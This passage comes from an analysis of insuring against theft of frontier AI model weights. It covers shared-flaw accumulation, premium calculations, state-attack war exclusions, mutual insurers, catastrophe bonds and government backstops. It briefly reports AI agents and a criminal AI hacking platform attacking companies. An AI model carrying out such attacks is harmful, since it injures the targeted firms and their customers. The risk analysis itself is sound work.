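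Trout's evidence on cyber insurance is more favourable. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion and a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 cost them between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but neither led to a large rise in premiums. Among the specialists that write the largest and most complex cyber policies, only about the worst-hit one in twenty paid out more than it collected between 2015 and 2017. As Trout acknowledges, insurers also protected themselves with exclusions and low limits for catastrophes, and a profitable market overall does not show that each customer paid the right price. (He also finds that nuclear insurers have priced a very rare risk well.)

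Profits are a weak test of whether an insurer has priced a rare disaster well, since one that ignored the risk could still go many years without such a loss. Past cyber claims are also a poor guide to the theft of weights. Trout notes in passing that the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which mattered greatly to national security, was largely uninsured. State espionage of that kind is probably the closest cyber equivalent to the theft of a leading model, and insurers have paid out very little for it.

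Trout's distinction is also easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Life insurers had been modelling pandemics for years, so the risk was imaginable, but other insurers had not connected it to their own policies.

Insurers can foresee the theft of weights much more clearly than what a thief might do with a stolen model over the next ten years. An insurer could therefore price a policy that paid for the investigation and an agreed value for the model with more confidence than one that paid for any harm the thief caused. Anticipating a risk can also reduce it. In the 1990s insurers heard so many warnings about the Y2K bug, which threatened to disrupt computers when the year 2000 arrived, that they excluded the losses and pressed customers to fix their systems.

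### Whether a crude price is worth having

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could price the risk of self-driving car crashes, because people see crashes and report them. They doubt insurers could do the same for most generative and agentic AI. Companies may hide incidents, and the victim of a hack may never learn that the attacker used AI. Experts also agree on few ways to make AI systems safer beyond broad ideas such as audits and attack tests.

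The first part of this argument is even stronger for weights, since the victim may not know a theft occurred. The last part is weaker, because although experts disagree about how much some controls would help, they agree that a custodian should limit who can copy the weights and how fast data can leave, and an auditor can measure both.

Trout thinks even crude premiums would help, because they make risky activity more expensive and competition pushes AI companies to do too much too soon. He adds that a government agency would also find AI risk hard to assess, since most of the experts work for those companies.

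A premium charged for each site that holds a decrypted copy of the weights would mainly affect small custodians. If an inference partner paid $2 million a year for each of ten sites, it would have a reason to close any site that earned less than that. The same charge would have little effect on a leading laboratory with billions of dollars in revenue.

Security conditions depend even less on an accurate price. In the model of three routes, a cap on outgoing data cuts the total risk by about the same proportion whether that risk is 0.25% or 15%, so an insurer could require the cap without knowing which figure was right. It would still have to choose a premium, and a custodian that thought the premium far too high could go without both the policy and the cap.

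## Losses that strike many custodians at once

In the first example, an insurer needed the premiums from 34 policies to pay one $50 million claim, so it could afford a theft only if its other customers' weights weren't stolen too. Fire insurers can count on losses being spread out, because houses in different cities rarely burn down for the same reason. But one flaw or one attacker could lead to thefts of model weights from many custodians in the same year, a problem insurers call accumulation.

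### What custodians have in common

Custodians of leading models depend on the same few suppliers. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, describes a study in which the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics found that three firms controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024. According to the study, one event can bring claims from unrelated customers on several kinds of policy at once. Hosts also buy similar chips and get their encryption hardware, key-management programs and open-source code from a few sources. A flaw in any of these could expose custodians that have no dealings with one another.

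Few attackers are capable of such a theft. A state agency that has spent years finding a way into a popular key-management program can reuse it against other custodians with little extra effort. It might choose not to, because the second-best model is worth much less to a state that already has the best one, and every further break-in makes the method more likely to be discovered. Extortionists have more reason to attack many custodians, because each additional victim might pay.

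AI makes it easier to attack many targets at once. If a human team breaks into custodians one after another, the later ones may have time to install a fix after the first victim raises the alarm. AI agents could attack all of them on the same night. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some work on an unreleased model, code-named Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability (Sellers 2026, *Insurers thought the threat to cyber was bad from AI*). A model at the critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without a human directing each step. OpenAI has since released models called Astra. Sellers also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had solved every puzzle in Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, by mid-2026, whereas GPT-4o solved 13% in 2024. Solving these puzzles is easier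 than getting terabytes out of a guarded data centre, but of all the things a thief needs, an exploitable flaw is the one that custodians are most likely to have in common.

Thefts that happen years apart can also lead to claims in the same year. Suppose a group steals weights from one custodian a year in 2027, 2028 and 2029. In 2029 the third victim finds the thief's software and describes it to the other two, who then find it on their own systems. Policies that pay on discovery suit weights in most respects, but here they would put all three claims in 2029.

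### One stolen model and many victims

A single theft can also cause many separate losses if the thief uses the model to attack other companies. Earlier in 2026, Russian-speaking hackers used the AI coding assistant Cursor to break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms, according to *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack Seven Firms* (Satter, 2026).

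*Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill* (Hinton, 2026) describes a hacking platform called MONST3R-AI, which the security company Bitsight found for sale on a criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen API keys, sets a budget and gives the AI agent a list of targets. The seller claimed to have found 1,072 weaknesses on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this. The platform depends on keys that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can cancel. A criminal with stolen weights would have to pay for computing power, but nobody could cut off their access to the model.

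These losses would mostly fall on the victims' insurers. Suppose criminals use a stolen model to break into 1,000 companies, each with an insured loss of $2 million. The total is $2 billion, and an insurer with a tenth of the market would pay $200 million. The victims' insurers could sue the custodian that lost the weights, but under wording like Beazley's, all the related claims might share one limit. If that limit were $500 million, they would bear the other $1.5 billion unless the custodian could pay it from its own assets. An insurer that covered both the custodian and a tenth of the victims could owe up to $700 million, less anything it recovered from other insurers.

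Some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model contributes to losses at many organisations, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), which quotes an executive at Verisk. Such a clause would be hard to apply to a stolen model, because the insurer would have to show that the same model was used in each attack. Without that evidence, the attacks would look like a rise in ordinary cybercrime.

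### Ten custodians and one shared flaw

In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers ten custodians with a limit of $500 million each, and each custodian has a 2% chance a year of a theft that uses up its limit. The insurer's expected loss is ten times 2% of $500 million, or $100 million a year.

The insurer also needs capital, money its owners stand to lose, to pay claims in a bad year. A common test is the 1-in-200-year loss, the amount that a year's claims have at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding. If the thefts are independent, the chance of two or more in a year is 1.6%, and of three or more, less than 0.1%. The 1-in-200-year loss is therefore two thefts, or $1 billion.

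Now suppose half of each custodian's risk comes from a flaw in a program that all ten use. Each year there is a 1% chance that a thief exploits the flaw and takes all ten sets of weights, and each custodian has a separate 1% chance of a theft for some other reason. The expected loss is still about $100 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss is now $5 billion, because a loss that large has a 1% chance. If the insurer holds capital for the gap between the expected loss and the 1-in-200-year loss, and investors want 10% a year on that capital, the premiums before expenses are as follows.

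| | Independent thefts | One flaw shared by all ten | Two programs, each used by five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $1 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Yearly cost of capital | $90 million | $490 million | $240 million |
| Total premium | $190 million | $590 million | $340 million |
| Premium as a share of the limit | 3.8% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

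The shared flaw triples the premium, although no custodian is individually more likely to lose its weights. An auditor who visited each one separately would find no reason to raise any of their premiums. The insurer has to know which products each customer uses and add up the policy limits of all the customers that use each one.

The last column shows what happens if five custodians switch to a rival program that is just as likely to have a flaw. The premium falls from 11.8% to 6.8% of the limit, a saving of $250 million a year, so the insurer could afford to pay some customers to switch. Switching spreads the insurer's losses, but it can make a leak more likely for an owner whose model is held in full by two hosts. The chance of a leak through a flaw is 1% if both hosts use the same program and about 2% if they use different ones, because a thief who can exploit either program gets the model.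 Using different programs does protect weights that are split between hosts.

The 1-in-200-year test can also miss the danger entirely. If the shared flaw had a 0.4% chance of exploitation and each custodian's separate risk were 1.6%, the test would give $1 billion, the same as for independent thefts. An insurer that held only that much would go bankrupt if the flaw were exploited.

### NotPetya, Merck and CrowdStrike

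Cyber insurers have several times faced losses that hit many policyholders at once. NotPetya, a $3 billion attack in 2017, spread malicious software from Ukraine to companies around the world. Western governments blamed Russia for it. WannaCry, another outbreak that year, cost insurers only $60 million, according to Trout.

The US drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. Its property policy covered all risks except those it excluded, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*. The insurers argued that the policy's war exclusion applied, but a New Jersey court disagreed. The court read the exclusion as covering only traditional warfare, according to Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a law firm's critique of the ruling. The insurers lost for that reason, not because the attacker was unidentified. Kennedys thinks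 the court was wrong because the clause also mentioned "hostile" acts. Merck and its insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed Windows computers in many countries but cost insurers no more than half as much as NotPetya. Most of the affected companies' losses stopped once they repaired their machines. A company whose weights are stolen can't end its losses with a repair. Each theft could use up the policy's whole limit, so ten customers could cost insurers more than NotPetya did. A $5 billion loss would be about a third of the premiums that all cyber insurers collected last year, which Munich Re put at nearly $15 billion, according to Claims Journal.

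### Scenarios for a cyber catastrophe

Insurers estimate the size of future catastrophes in two main ways. Probabilistic models simulate thousands of possible years, while deterministic scenarios project the cost of one imagined event. The Geneva Association (2023), an insurer-funded research group, covers both in its report on cyber accumulation and accepts that some of the uncertainty cannot be removed.

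Trout collects seven published estimates. Those that count only insured losses are all within a fairly narrow range:

| Year | Area | Insured loss | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | World | £20 billion | Largest probable loss, with no stated frequency |
| 2019 | United States | $23.8 billion | Chosen scenarios |
| 2022 | United Kingdom | £29 billion | Chosen scenarios |
| 2023 | United States | $30 billion | 1-in-250-year loss |

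The agreement offers limited reassurance, because the estimate for the United Kingdom alone is higher than the one for the whole world. Two other studies put the wider cost to the US economy over five years at more than $1 trillion. Trout thinks the estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten once one allows for their different definitions, but that would still be a wide range for an insurer deciding how much capital to hold.

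An insurer of weights could start more simply by listing the ten or twenty products its custodians depend on, assuming that a thief exploits each in turn, and counting the policies that would have to pay. It would not need to estimate probabilities, and it could use the result to cap the total policy limits that depend on any one product. With a cap of $2 billion, it could cover four custodians that used the same key-management program at $500 million each, and a fifth would have to use a different program or buy its policy elsewhere.

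### A state theft under the Lloyd's clauses

Insurers can also limit their exposure to simultaneous losses with a war exclusion, because a state is among the most likely causes of many thefts at once. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told its insurers to deal explicitly with state-backed attacks in their cyber policies. According to Latham & Watkins' *War Exclusion Developments in Cyber Insurance Policies* (2023), the policies must exclude attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities, and must set out how the parties will decide which state was responsible.

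The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, has published four types of model clause. The strictest, *LMA5564A* (2025), excludes every loss from a state's cyber operation. *LMA5565B* (2025) covers some operations up to a separate limit, and *LMA5566A* (2025) and *LMA5567A* (2025) are milder still. Insurers can choose among them or write their own. The table shows what an insurer would pay under each if a foreign state stole weights in peacetime.

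| Clause type | Payment for the theft |
| --- | --- |
| LMA5564 | None |
| LMA5565 | Up to a separate limit, or nothing if the policy does not state one |
| LMA5566 | Up to the full limit, unless the operation creates an "impacted state" |
| LMA5567 | As LMA5566, but machines outside the impacted state remain covered |

An impacted state is, roughly, a country whose essential services, security or defence have suffered major harm. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* describes similar tests in wordings from Beazley and the broker Marsh. A custodian could argue that copying a file harms no essential service, since the model keeps working. But the insurer could answer that the theft of the country's best model did major harm to its security, and officials might well have said so in public. This argument is stronger for more dangerous models, so cover under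 the milder clauses is least certain for the most serious thefts. Under LMA5567, a US developer whose weights a state stole from a data centre in Ireland might have cover that it would lack for the same theft in Virginia.

Whether a war exclusion applies to a theft of weights also depends on how it defines a cyber operation. Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* (2025), an original version from 2021, lists disrupting, denying, degrading, manipulating or destroying information. It doesn't list copying, so a custodian with this older wording could argue that a theft of weights falls outside the exclusion. A thief who altered the logs to hide the theft would have manipulated information, which would help the insurer. The newer definition in Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA5564B* (2025) includes "copy" and "remove", so it plainly covers a theft of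 weights.

The example of the ten custodians shows why insurers want these clauses. Suppose a state would exploit the shared flaw, criminals or employees would commit the other thefts, and the insurer could always prove who was responsible.

| Treatment of state thefts | Premium as a share of the limit | Fall in expected claims if controls halved the chance of the shared theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
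| Covered in full | 11.8% | $25 million a year |
| Covered up to $100 million per custodian | 3.1% | $5 million a year |
| Excluded | 1.9% | Nothing |

Excluding state thefts cuts the premium by more than four-fifths, which might appeal to a custodian that mainly fears criminals. But the exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to care about the attackers who most justify higher security. If the aim is to improve security, the separate limit is a better compromise, because the insurer still bears some of the loss from state thefts and the premium stays affordable.

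### Who has to prove that a state did it

Insurers normally have to prove that an exclusion applies, as Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) points out, and Lloyd's war and cyber operation clauses keep this rule. Under Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2025), the main evidence is whether the government of the country where the computers are located blames another state. If that government says nothing, the insurer must prove its case with whatever evidence is available. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) lets the insurer rely on a reasonable inference. The newer Lloyd's clauses that address attribution ask both sides to consider objectively reasonable evidence, which may include a government's statement.

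Suppose a US host finds that somebody copied a developer's weights two years ago. Investigators recognise software that a group linked to a foreign state has used before, but other groups have since obtained it. US intelligence agencies may know who copied the weights and decline to say, because an accusation could reveal how they found out. The insurer would then have to pay unless it could persuade a court, with the investigators' evidence alone, that the foreign state was responsible.

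This uncertainty greatly reduces the exclusion's value. If the insurer expected to prove a state's involvement in only four cases out of ten, it would still have a 0.6% chance a year of paying all ten custodians in full. Its 1-in-200-year loss would still be $5 billion, and the premium would fall only from 11.8% to about 11.4% of the limit. The custodians might also have to go to court to collect on their cover, as Merck did.

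A clause that excludes thefts by states gives neither side a good reason to investigate impartially. The insurer avoids paying if a state is to blame, while the custodian, which controls the logs, benefits if nobody finds out who was responsible. A policy could reduce this conflict by having both sides choose a panel of investigators before any theft and agree to accept its finding. The panel would still lack the government's secret evidence, so the policy would also have to say whether the insurer pays if the panel can't decide.

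### How much cover insurers could supply

According to Trout, the largest single liability and property policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars. A company would need several of them to reach his overall ceiling of about $20 billion. His ceiling of about $500 million for catastrophic AI liability is the least certain of the three figures because it comes from conversations with insurers, but it is also the most relevant to the theft of weights.

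Lack of money does not explain the gap between $500 million and $20 billion. Trout puts the surplus of US property and casualty insurers, the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe, at about $1.1 trillion. That is more than 200 times the $5 billion that the ten custodians could claim together, although the same surplus also backs every house, car and factory the insurers cover. For the boom in large construction projects, Swiss Re Institute (2026) similarly finds that the main constraint is whether the risks are insurable, rather than whether insurers have the capital. To cover weights, an insurer would have to accept that one unknown flaw could lead to claims on all its policies, without being able to say how likely that is.

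Losses from the use of a stolen model could fall on many companies, since nothing limits how many a thief might attack. In the study that Hinton reports, Swiss Re says that extreme accumulations of cyber losses exceed what private insurers can bear "by definition". Swiss Re would benefit if governments took on the worst losses, and its claim does not show where that limit lies. The Geneva Association cites a study which found that meeting even the more cautious forecasts of growth in cyber insurance would require five times as much capital.

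### What insurers said after the summer of 2026

Before the AI hacking incidents, some insurers were relaxed. *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026) reports that in June the insurance executive Jim Williamson said the media tended to exaggerate the danger from Mythos, and argued that defenders had more advantages than attackers. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July, and Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had attacked companies.

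Claims Journal reported in late August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording, and that most insurers were explaining how existing cover applied to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE's head of cyber called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". The head of Armilla said the harder cases were those with no conventional attacker. Jones (2026) reports in *Insurance sector begins to offer clarity on AI-related cyber claims* that Beazley confirmed in September that it would cover attacks in which the attacker used AI. Jones notes that AI has also increased the pressure to establish whether the industry could afford billions in losses from one catastrophe.

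Beazley's promise is good for customers, but it does not reduce accumulation. If AI is an amplifier, it can increase many claims at once, and an insurer that covers AI attacks in every policy must count all of them toward its total exposure. Silent cover makes this harder, because an insurer can't easily count its exposure to an event that its policies don't mention. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports a September finding by RAND, based on regulatory filings, that most insurers were still silent. Some insurers have started to use separate limits. QBE and others, for example, now cap what they pay when criminals use a stolen key to run up a customer's AI bill.

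Cyber insurance rates have fallen for four consecutive years, according to Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*. They were still falling in October, even as JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that AI had increased cyber risk tenfold (Sellers, 2026, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*). Competition and few large claims could explain the decline, but neither is evidence that the risk of a shared loss is small. If thefts from the ten custodians are independent, the insurer has a 36% chance of going five years without a claim. If half the risk comes from a shared flaw, the chance is 58%, because the losses are concentrated in fewer years. An insurer that set prices by its recent claims would therefore be more likely to cut them for customers with a shared flaw, who are the more dangerous group to insure.

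## Mutual insurers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops

Commercial insurers would probably refuse to sell one AI developer much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover. In the 1950s, no insurer would cover a US nuclear power reactor at all. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and most proposals to insure the worst AI risks are modeled on the arrangements that grew up around it.

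### Insurance for US nuclear plants

The act deals with harm to the public outside the plant. An operator must buy as much private cover as the market offers. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, whoever was at fault. The amounts below took effect in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private policy | American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers | $500 million per site |
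| Contributions after an accident | The operators of all the roughly 95 reactors | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion in all |
| Anything more | Nobody in advance, though Congress has promised to consider what victims need | Not fixed |

Operators pay into the second layer only if an accident uses up the first, which has never happened. ANI paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The government originally promised $500 million on top of the private insurers' $60 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing that promise with the operators' contributions, and by 1982 these had grown enough for the government to withdraw.

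According to Trout, ANI's engineers inspect the plants and give each one an Engineering Rating Factor, which raises or lowers its premium. Most operators insure separately against damage to the plant itself with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that utilities set up in 1980. Federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of this cover to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor.

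The operators also founded a peer-review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), months after Three Mile Island. It sends teams that include engineers from other utilities to grade each plant. The industry's chief executives learn one another's grades, and NEIL considers the grades when setting premiums. Reddy, in a newsletter on AI liability, argues that INPO emerged partly because operators realised that another operator's negligence could cost them money. Unplanned shutdowns fell sharply in the following years, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the decline can't be credited to insurers and peer reviewers alone.

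Several conditions made such close supervision possible. There were few plants, of two basic designs, so an engineer who knew one plant could judge another. The law defined who would pay. The operator's insurance pays even if a supplier caused the accident, and after a serious accident the operator gives up most of its usual legal defences. Operators also had to buy this insurance. Utilities were mostly local monopolies at the time, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. And a large release of radiation is easy to detect.

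Model weights fit this approach only partly. There are few leading developers, but they compete fiercely and change their systems every few months. Insurance is not compulsory, liability for what a thief does with a stolen model is unsettled, and a theft may leave no trace.

### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Compulsory cover is the condition legislators could copy most easily, and Trout compares two ways to do it. One law would make many AI companies buy modest cover for a wide range of harms. The other would apply only to a few major developers and require cover for named catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more. This second law would accept only highly rated insurers and would not let a developer use its own captive insurer.

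Trout expects little from the broad law. The control in the earlier example costs $4 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 2% to 1%. If the law required $25 million of cover, the control would save the insurer $250,000 a year, too little to fund a discount that would persuade anyone to buy it. With a $2 billion limit and a theft that uses all of it, the same control would save the insurer $20 million a year.

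The narrow law would also change who sells the cover. A developer that needed $2 billion could buy only about a quarter of it on the commercial market, and the rules on ratings and captives would stop it from filling the gap with a thinly funded insurer of its own. The easiest way for developers to comply would be to found a mutual together. If they failed to, Trout would have the government put them into a compulsory pool. He prefers a mutual, since scholars agree that mutuals tend to create less moral hazard than insurers with outside shareholders. The members know the business, can put pressure on one another, and keep the savings when losses fall. Nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals.

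Whether this law would make weights more secure depends on which catastrophes it names. A theft by itself need not be a catastrophe for anyone except the owner, so the law would also have to name harm done with the stolen model, by the thief or by anyone the thief supplied. Otherwise the mutual would have strong reasons to test what its members' models do but little reason to check how members store the weights.

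### The proposal for a frontier AI mutual

In September 2026 Dattani, Kvist and Trout of AIUC, which sells AI insurance, made the case for such a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They argue that current liability law won't manage the risks of the most advanced AI, because courts are slow and lack expertise, and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than an expert investigation of what went wrong. Their mutual would put the developers' own money at stake, and it would enforce standards, have peers review incidents, and pool safety research. In an earlier article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they credit America's first fire mutual, which Benjamin Franklin helped to found in Philadelphia in 1752, with encouraging brick houses, better fire-fighting equipment and safer habits.

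A mutual could give rival developers a financial reason to care about one another's security. Suppose six developers each carry a $500 million policy from ordinary insurers, and each promises up to $250 million towards any member's loss above that. The victim's policy and the six promises would together cover a $2 billion theft. If each developer has a 2% chance a year of such a theft, each can expect to pay an average of $25 million a year for thefts from the other five.

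Suppose one member considers the $4 million control, which would halve its risk. Counting only the shared layer, the control would save that member $2.5 million a year, so the member wouldn't buy it. The other five would together save $12.5 million a year, so they have good reason to make the control a condition of membership. Sharing losses weakens each member's reason to be careful, so a mutual that did so without inspecting anyone would probably make things worse. Charging more to members with poor inspection scores, as ANI does, would restore some of the incentive.

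Each of the three jobs could help to protect weights. A common standard could limit how many people may copy a model and require each member to use only hosts that the mutual has inspected, which would bring in smaller custodians that the law didn't cover. Competing insurers won't pay for research their rivals can use, but members of a mutual could fund it together. For example, six members could split the cost of a $60 million programme on isolated networks, and none could undercut the others by skipping it.

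Reviewing incidents may be the most useful thing a mutual insurer could do. Thefts of model weights are so rare that one developer might never see two, but the mutual's investigators would see every member's. They could also study near misses, which don't lead to lawsuits. Members would want these reviews kept out of court, which would probably require a law. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies on the same kind of secrecy. In 1992 a US appeals court allowed the nuclear regulator to keep INPO's reports from the public.

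A mutual with only six members can't spread its risk. If a thief used one shared flaw to steal from three of them in the same year, each member could owe $750 million. The mutual would need reinsurance or some other outside money.

### Whether rivals would let each other inspect

Developers have reasons to refuse to join a mutual insurer. A rival's inspector would see a laboratory's weak points and how it arranges its computing, which is commercially valuable information. A member might push for rules that cost it little but cost a competitor a lot, or that kept new companies out. Such agreements among competitors would also need clearance under competition law.

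*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage, to give each firm a reason to monitor the others and to slow a race that rewards carelessness. The proposal would copy the second nuclear layer without first requiring anyone to insure. The firms might then form a mutual because they wanted protection from one another. Many large US law firms insure one another through mutuals, although they compete hard for clients and hold secrets of their own, as an account of the proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out.

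The law firms' mutual is an encouraging precedent for confidentiality but a weaker one for security, since it doesn't need a map of its members' networks. The nuclear industry used both permanent inspectors, at ANI, and engineers on loan from other members, at INPO. For weights, ANI's kind seems better, because permanent staff who may not move to a member for some years would be easier to trust than a rival's engineers. Members would then see only scores. Some developers already give outsiders broad access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent reviewers with access like an employee's. But the mutual's own files would become one of the best targets in the industry, so its security would need to be at least as strong as its members'.

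### How a catastrophe bond works

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Beazley sold the first one for cyberattacks in 2023, for $45 million. Under the proposal, the developer sets up a separate legal entity that holds investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, much like a premium. If a defined catastrophe happens before the bond ends, the entity pays out some or all of the money and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise, they get all of it back.

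Investors in catastrophe bonds want a return well above the loss they expect. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the fund each year and add four to six times that amount because the risk is new and hard to model. The resulting coupon is 10% to 14%. If five laboratories each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would cover the coupons on a fund of $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, depending partly on whether governments made the bonds compulsory.

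Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money in advance, so a shared flaw can't bankrupt the insurer as it could with ordinary policies. But bondholders don't send engineers to check a developer's security. Reti and Weil would link each developer's coupon to an independent index of its safety practices. On a $100 million bond, cutting the coupon from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year, about what the control in the example costs. The lower coupon would reward weight security only if the index measured it, and the evaluation bodies Reti and Weil expect to build the index from mostly study what models can do.

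They also suggest that if nobody would buy a bond at a plausible price, that would be a sign that the danger is greater than developers assumed. Investors could equally be staying away because they had no idea how to judge the danger. An AI disaster would probably also lower the price of technology shares, which makes these bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds to anyone who owns such shares.

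### A trigger for a theft that may stay hidden

Reti and Weil describe three kinds of trigger: a court award, a measurable event, and total losses across the industry. The table applies them to model weights and adds a fourth.

| Trigger | What would set it off | Main weakness for weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court award | A court makes the developer pay for harm done with a stolen copy | Comes years late and needs somebody to trace the copy |
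| Measurable event | Somebody publishes a file that matches the weights | Misses a thief who keeps the model private |
| Industry losses | Claims from AI-assisted attacks pass a set total | Mixes stolen models with ordinary crime and spares the careless developer |
| Expert finding | A panel concludes that a usable copy left the custodian's control | Depends on logs that the thief may have altered |

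The clearest trigger for a catastrophe bond is the publication of leaked weights. The developer could deposit a sealed sample of its weights with a trustee when it sold the bond, and the trustee could later compare the sample with a leaked file. Compressing the model wouldn't hide the match, because the compressed weights would still be close to the originals. This trigger would have covered the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, but it would miss a theft by a state that kept the model to itself.

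Confirming a private theft takes the expert panel and more time. Suppose thefts are equally likely at any point in a three-year bond, and half of those still hidden come to light each year. About 58% would be discovered by the end of the bond, and about 89% within two more years. The entity could keep the money for those two years, but investors would expect payment for the wait, so the cover would cost more. Reti and Weil's idea of a two-stage trigger suits this case. Strong evidence of copying would move the money into escrow, and the entity would release it only after the panel or a court confirmed the theft.

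The bond should pay victims or cover the developer's proven losses, because a fixed sum could exceed the value of an ageing model. A tradeable bond also gives thieves a new way to make money, since a thief could bet against it and then publish the stolen weights. This is another reason to pay only part of the money when weights are published.

### Government backstops

No mutual or bond of these sizes could pay for a $100 billion disaster. Trout and colleagues expect the largest AI risks to need all of these devices together, plus special liability rules and a government backstop. They warn that insurers can make a disaster worse by withdrawing cover after it. In their worst case, about $100 billion of direct damage leads to several trillion dollars of lost output, because cover disappears just as an economic slowdown begins. After the attacks of September 2001, the loss of terrorism cover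 held up building projects and grounded aircraft.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, but their customers may decline it. If the Treasury certifies an attack and total insured losses exceed $200 million, each insurer bears its own losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines the act covers. The government pays 80% of the rest, up to an overall cap of $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and a $500 million loss would therefore bear $260 million and the government $240 million. The government charges nothing beforehand but can recover money later through a surcharge on policyholders. The programme paid no claims in its first two decades.

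The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program wouldn't help a custodian whose model weights were stolen. The Treasury can certify only an act that is violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure and that aims to coerce the public or influence the government. A quiet theft of weights meets neither condition. If terrorists later used the stolen model in an attack, the programme could help to pay the victims' insurers, who might then have less reason to try to recover their losses from the custodian.

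In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants the government to extend the programme's exercise in pricing hypothetical attacks to cover the most severe AI risks. An insurer that had to estimate its losses from a theft at three named laboratories would have to find out which of its customers depended on the same suppliers.

Two proposals would build a backstop for AI in layers. Allen wants Congress to prepare one, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, for catastrophic losses that hit many companies together. He would introduce it in stages, starting with a federal database of AI incidents, since nobody can price the lower layers without that data. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private liability insurance for developers of the most advanced models, an industry-run pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance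 for extreme losses.

The nuclear operators' pool pays for rare, very large accidents, which is why each operator watches the others. Stetler's AI pool would cover frequent, moderate losses and leave the rare ones to the government. That seems backwards for model weights. Thefts are rare and the losses possibly enormous, so rivals in the pool would have little at stake in preventing them.

### Whether a backstop weakens care

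Charity hazard is economists' term for the carelessness that comes from expecting a rescue. Suppose a stolen model has a 0.2% chance a year of causing $10 billion of harm, and the developer has $2 billion of insurance and enough assets to cover the rest. Its expected uninsured loss is $16 million a year. If the government paid everything above $2 billion and never asked for it back, the developer would have none of its own money at stake. Trout thinks the worst arrangement is a national compensation fund like the one for US oil spills, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel and so charges careful and careless companies the same rate. He considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

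There are several replies to the objection that a backstop weakens the incentive to take care. The government can recover its payments from the developer or from the whole industry, as the nuclear scheme does. It may be the insurer of last resort anyway, since it probably wouldn't leave the victims of a huge disaster unpaid. An explicit promise at least lets it charge for the cover and set conditions. And a small custodian that could never pay $10 billion had no incentive from that liability in the first place, so a backstop doesn't weaken it.

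*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes requiring developers to buy an indemnity from the government, at a fee that rises with their risk. A developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pay $100 million a year, and halving that chance would halve the fee. The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers' own.

He would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage the experts to answer honestly. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a developer's risk exceeds 0.1%, and also predicts how the others will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted earn a bonus. For example, if the experts predicted that 25% would say yes and 40% do, those who said yes gain. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so answering honestly is usually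 the best strategy. However, the bonus would have to be large to outweigh an employee's interest in lowering their employer's fee by tens of millions of dollars. The method also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so experts can answer honestly and still be wrong about a theft nobody has seen.

### Private rules, lobbying and companies that can pay for themselves

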